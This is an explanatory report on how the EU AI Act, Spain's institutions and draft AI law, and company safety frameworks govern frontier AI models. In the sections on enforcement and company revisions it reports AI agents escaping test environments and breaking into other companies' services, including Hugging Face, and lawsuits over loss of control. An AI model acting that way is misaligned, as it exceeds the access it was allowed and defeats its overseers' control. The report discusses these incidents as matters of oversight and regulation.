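# Safety governance of frontier AI in the EU and Spain: public rules and company safety frameworks

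## Who governs advanced AI models in Spain and the EU

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The rules cover AI on sale or in use in the Union wherever its developer is based, which matters in Spain because most of the strongest models available there come from American companies.

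Those companies also write their own safety rules. Spain has an AI supervision agency, a ministry with an AI directorate, and a national AI bill that reached Congress in 2026. Who can compel a developer to act depends first on the distinction the Act makes throughout between AI models and AI systems.

### One model, two products

An American company might train a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. It might then use the model to build a chatbot with an app, user accounts and a subscription, and also sell other companies access to the model itself. A Spanish bank could buy that access and build a tool that reads loan applications and scores how likely each applicant is to repay.

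Legally, the company trained a general-purpose AI model, while the chatbot and the loan tool are AI systems. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In practice, a system differs from a model mostly in having a part that users interact with. The Commission counts an interface as a system component, and for the same reason it regards an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) as normally a system that contains a model.

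Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it to their own use under their own name is also its provider. The American company is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The bank is the provider of the loan tool and also its "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses a system professionally. If the bank had bought a finished tool from a software firm, that firm would be the provider and the bank only the deployer.

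The rules on models still apply when a developer keeps its model to itself and sells only the chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system that people can use. Models that serve purely internal and inessential processes and do not affect anyone's rights are exempt, unless they are models with systemic risk.

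The AI Omnibus, the amending law officially titled the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems built on a model made by the same developer or another company in its group. In the example, the AI Office therefore supervises both the American company's model and its chatbot, while a national authority still supervises the bank's loan tool.

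Which authority supervises an AI system depends mainly on who built it. If the American company sold the bank a finished credit-scoring tool, the AI Office would supervise the seller and a Spanish authority would supervise the bank's use of the tool. If a bank built a loan tool on its own general-purpose model, the national financial supervisor would still oversee the tool, because the Omnibus exempts systems provided by financial institutions from the AI Office's supervision. Other exceptions leave critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices to national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model.

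The same split governs the Act's newest rule, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will both enforce it. The AI Office would normally handle an image generator from the developer of the underlying model, while a national authority would handle a small app built on another developer's model.

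The bank's loan tool assesses creditworthiness, which puts it on the Act's list of high-risk systems. The requirements for systems on that list apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The bank must already follow the Act's general bans, such as the ban on social scoring.

### Frontier models, systemic risk and voluntary documents

The industry calls the most capable general-purpose models at any given time "frontier models". EU law does not use the term, and its nearest equivalent is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's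 reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

That last phrase explains much of the case for supervising models separately. A weakness in the American company's model could turn up in the chatbot, in the bank's tool and in every other product on the same model, and a regulator looking at one product would see only part of it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers in view:

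- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over AI
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risks, mainly because of how much computation went into training, must also address those large-scale risks.

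Developers made promises about the same risks before the Act imposed any obligations on them. A company safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise to withhold a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until suitable safeguards are in place. The developer writes the framework, can change it, and judges whether it has complied.

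Providers may sign a code of practice to show that they meet duties that bind them whether or not they sign. The relevant code for frontier models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but they have not necessarily signed the code for models. The EU's legislators describe these codes as having limited legal effect. Signing one does not create a presumption that the company complies, although a provider may rely on a code once it has been officially assessed as adequate.

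### Why the Act applies in Spain without a Spanish law

The AI Act is a regulation, which is law in every EU member state from the date it applies. A directive, the other main form of EU legislation, sets a result that each member state must pass its own law to reach. The Omnibus that amends the AI Act ends with the standard formula, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The American company's duty to document its model has therefore applied in Spain since 2 August 2025, without a vote in the Spanish parliament.

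National governments still have some duties. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections. It must also name at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Each state must also provide a supervised testing programme for new systems and set penalties for breaches of the Act.

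In the preamble to its AI bill, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the Spanish government accepts that the EU AI Act applies directly and says the bill adds no requirements to the European ones. But it argues that in Spain only a norm with the rank of a statute can define offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. If that is right, a company that offers an AI system in Spain can be under a duty for years before any Spanish authority can fine it for a breach.

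This gap does not affect general-purpose models, because the Act itself lets the Commission fine their providers. The bill therefore excludes offences that EU law leaves to the Commission to supervise, and the government gives those involving general-purpose models as its example.

National delays have already affected the whole EU. Legislators cited the late creation of national authorities and missing technical standards when they postponed the high-risk rules. As enforcement began, the European Commission also warned that enforcement would depend partly on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

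### The bodies involved

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Where the Act mentions the AI Office, it legally means the Commission. The Office can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

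Two other European bodies have advisory roles. The European AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and helps them and the Commission apply the Act consistently. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as its chair. The Scientific Panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, consists of 60 independent experts who help the AI Office and the national authorities enforce the Act.

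The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña, received its statute by royal decree in August 2023, about a year before the Act entered into force. Under the bill, AESIA would be the market surveillance authority for systems that no other body covers. The other authorities would include the data protection agency, the judiciary's governing council and the financial supervisors. The Banco de España, the central bank, would supervise the loan tool in the example.

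The Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service makes Spain's national AI policy. Its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence drafts the rules and would also act as notifying authority under the bill.

The ministry's political leadership is about to change. The conservative Partido Popular won the general election of 29 November 2026 with 132 seats, and RTVE's *El PP gana las elecciones y logra con Vox una holgada mayoría* (2026) reports that it has a comfortable absolute majority together with Vox, a party further to the right. Pedro Sánchez's government stays on as caretaker. A new Congress will replace the one that received the AI bill in June. According to Antena 3's *Resultado de las elecciones generales 2026, en directo* (2026), the new chambers convene on 23 December and can vote on a new prime minister on 4 or 5 January at the earliest.

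### Main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 8 June 2026 | The governing bureau of Spain's Congress sends the AI bill to committee; publication follows on 12 June |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the model duties |
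| 29 November 2026 | Spain holds a general election |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements for high-risk systems such as credit-scoring tools begin to apply |

Model providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaching those duties until August 2026. It began using its new powers that month, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

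In early November the AI Office put further questions to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and got into other companies' services. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Both companies publish their own safety frameworks. This section explains which promises in those frameworks a public authority can now enforce, and which authority would do it.

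## Company safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks cover only the most serious harms, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people or AI that escapes human control.

The procedure is much the same in all three. The developer names a capability that could cause severe harm and defines a threshold, the level at which that capability would become dangerous. It then tests new models for the capability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether to release the model or continue developing it.

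### A biological threshold in three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

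Anthropic itself judges whether its model has crossed the threshold, based on all the available evidence, because the policy sets no fixed test or pass mark. The company stopped using prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early.

For models past the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), checks on users who receive exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. They also include security measures for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter.

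The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists worldwide with the necessary expertise. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

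Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They base their decision on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors, only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create.

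Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's case as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which it calls "Tracked Categories". Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help creating a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation,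 and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might look like only a small step beyond the last. Anthropic's higher threshold uses a similar baseline, a world with no AI better than the best of 2023.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Before general release of such a model, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company's own governance bodies review the safety case.

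The thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and each company interprets its own thresholds. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to go through similar steps, but they must also show the results to the AI Office.

OpenAI's highest threshold led the company to narrow the release of Astra, its strongest model, but not to withhold it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the unreleased model. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and AFP reported two days later that the rollout to selected customers had begun.

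### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. This rule applied regardless of what competitors did.

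Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that unconditional pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It also argues in the policy that if one developer stopped development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

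Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies if a competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision with the company.

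A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the earlier text was clearly written as unconditional. If Anthropic had always meant to act only when others did, the commenter argued, it could have written that. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the abandoned commitment in a longer list of complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly choices the company had made in favor of safety, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model.

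*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, and it values the new public reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

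Anthropic's argument has some force against a long pause by one company acting alone. But the old pledge was useful to outsiders because it did not depend on competitors, so outsiders could check it by seeing whether the safeguards existed. Under the new text, they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is and how good its rivals' safeguards are, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell.

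The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No one else has to consent. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

Anthropic has used the same power to make smaller revisions. In its online record of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Between April and July 2026 it issued four more versions after version 3.0, some of which added controls. One let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer.

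The policy also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result.

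### A threshold crossed before a stock market listing

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. The July revision added that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

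On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

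Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this finding on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

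The threshold calls for central logs of all critical AI development work, regular tests of how Claude behaves, and ambitious security projects. It can also require an outside review, but only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks proactive and denied that any incident had prompted it. He also said that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety work. The delay suggests that a company can still slow down without the old pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he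 calls such steps voluntary and proposes legislation based on the same principles.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI issued the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The company also stopped tracking persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Fortune, 2025) noted that mass manipulation no longer counted among the critical risks.

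OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed responses outside the framework. The framework's first version had set the Critical level for persuasion at a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief that went against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider social response did not excuse OpenAI from tracking this risk.

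*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a second change, a clause that allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It added the clause ten months before Anthropic made its own pledge conditional.

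The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the revised structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to models that misbehave inside the company before release. But it argues that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't say how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules again, Axios reported. The previous month, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

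### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

At the intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Mistral AI of France was the only one from the EU. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

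Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, twelve developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The commitments produced new documents but named no body to check their contents or rule on breaches. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop, because the company's firm commitments to delay now depend on its competitors' position.

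The governments signed separate texts. The EU joined the Seoul Declaration with ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy, but not Spain. Spain and the EU both signed the broader ministerial statement the next day. The statement supports common work on risk thresholds and safety testing but creates no legal duties for companies or governments.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

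The 2026 incidents shifted the debate from companies' written frameworks to access for outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside a company with the access of an employee. The paper explains that testing the finished model can come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

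Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and said they would have "employee-like access". No standards existed for what that access should include.

Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts that relationship with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess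 a laboratory they have other significant business with.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, goes further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and that METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

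OpenAI announced its programme with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other material, depending on the task. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people can work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access.

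Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

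The dispute is partly about which promise OpenAI was trying to keep. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

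Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but not the pledge that Altman, the company's chief executive, made 17 days before the accord was signed. The accord commits OpenAI to an independent assessment, which is a much lower bar than the employee-level access Altman promised.

### How independent graders score the frameworks

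The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F in six areas, including their safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

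Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve company frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve documents would have scored only 52%.

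Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capability level at which they would stop development. These scores depend on the choice of criteria and on what a company writes down, so a firm with good but unwritten practices would score poorly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework.

In 2026, METR has tested the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusions by reviewing several of the company's Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method of one report but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review can be more informative than a grade, but it depends on the company's willingness to share its files.

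### Who can hold a company to its word

Most of the people who can enforce a company's safety framework work for the company or have its permission to inspect its practices. Under its policy, Anthropic gives staff a channel for reporting breaches, protects them from retaliation and shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. None of these people can fine the company or order it to withhold a model.

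Investors have a stronger legal position once a company describes its safety framework in a prospectus. US securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements to shareholders, so Anthropic's account of its research threshold now has legal consequences, which the threshold alone did not. But this law protects buyers of shares, so a broken safety promise matters under it only if the breach affects the value of their investment.

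Laws that are not specific to AI may also apply to some promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has opened an inquiry into the leading laboratories. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaching a code of conduct can count as misleading, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the company has told customers that it is bound by the code. A Spanish consumer authority would struggle to apply that rule to most framework clauses. Anthropic's roadmap goals, for example, are explicitly not firm commitments.

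Companies have written separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and with the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal work. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy or differ from it. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, the document that a public authority can enforce leaves out some of the risks that led companies to write frameworks.

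## Which models carry systemic-risk duties under EU law

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models (which the Act now calls general-purpose models) out of the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments meet, were in their last weeks of negotiating the Act. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it had to find a text both sides would accept.

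### The 2023 negotiation

Spain had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models than for others. It also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Several governments, including France and Germany, objected because they thought the law should address the risks of AI systems without regulating the underlying models.

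Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a plan for supervision that Spain added on 7 November. Under the plan, only the Commission would investigate providers and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it could demand access to a model. For high-impact models, it would have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

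France, Germany and Italy responded on 18 November with a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they called "untested norms", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes the proposal as a U-turn intended to spare their domestic AI companies some regulation. The next day, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Tech Policy Press expected Parliament, which wanted binding duties, to resist.

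Spain adjusted its proposal again before the member states' ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The three countries' opposition was still the obstacle when the decisive talks opened on 6 December, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023).

The final Act has most of what Spain had proposed for foundation models. It has two tiers, and providers in the stricter one must carry out adversarial testing. The Commission alone supervises models and can demand access to them. The Act kept the open-source exemption, but only in the lower tier. France, Germany and Italy got a code of practice, but it accompanies binding duties rather than replacing them. Spain does not deserve all the credit, since the Commission's text of 19 November also kept the tiers.

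### How a model enters the stricter tier

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

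The Commission can adopt benchmarks for measuring high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, a model is also presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission asks them, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification includes the compute figure, to two significant digits, and how the provider calculated it.

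The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model harmless. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of what the provider must do as a result.

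The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its views.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the training-compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation among the criteria. The European Commission also mentions tests of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. A fairly small model could therefore qualify if it has many users. The provider of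 a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

If a company fails to notify the Commission as required, the Commission can both designate its model as a systemic-risk model and fine the company. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Estimating training compute

The common estimate for a large language model multiplies three numbers:

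**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to correct the parameters.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

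6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With the same data, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ and is above the threshold, which a model crosses at about 111 billion parameters.

The smaller model could still meet the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission allows estimates a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The law also counts cumulative computation, so the provider must add any later fine-tuning and the computation it used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Another 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the original training, would bring the model to the threshold.

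When counting a model's computation, a provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Providers can also estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed used. In the Commission's example, a model used 370,000 hours of H100 chip time, or about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 24 days.

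The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ training operations, as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose at all. The model must also be able to generate language, or make images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

### What each tier requires

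*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires all providers of general-purpose models to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The documentation must serve both the authorities and the companies that build on the model, which need to understand its capabilities and limits. The bank with the loan tool would depend on that information because it cannot inspect an American developer's training process. The copyright policy must respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

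The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the four duties that Article 55 adds for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The table also includes the duty to notify and, for providers outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there.

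| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
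| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
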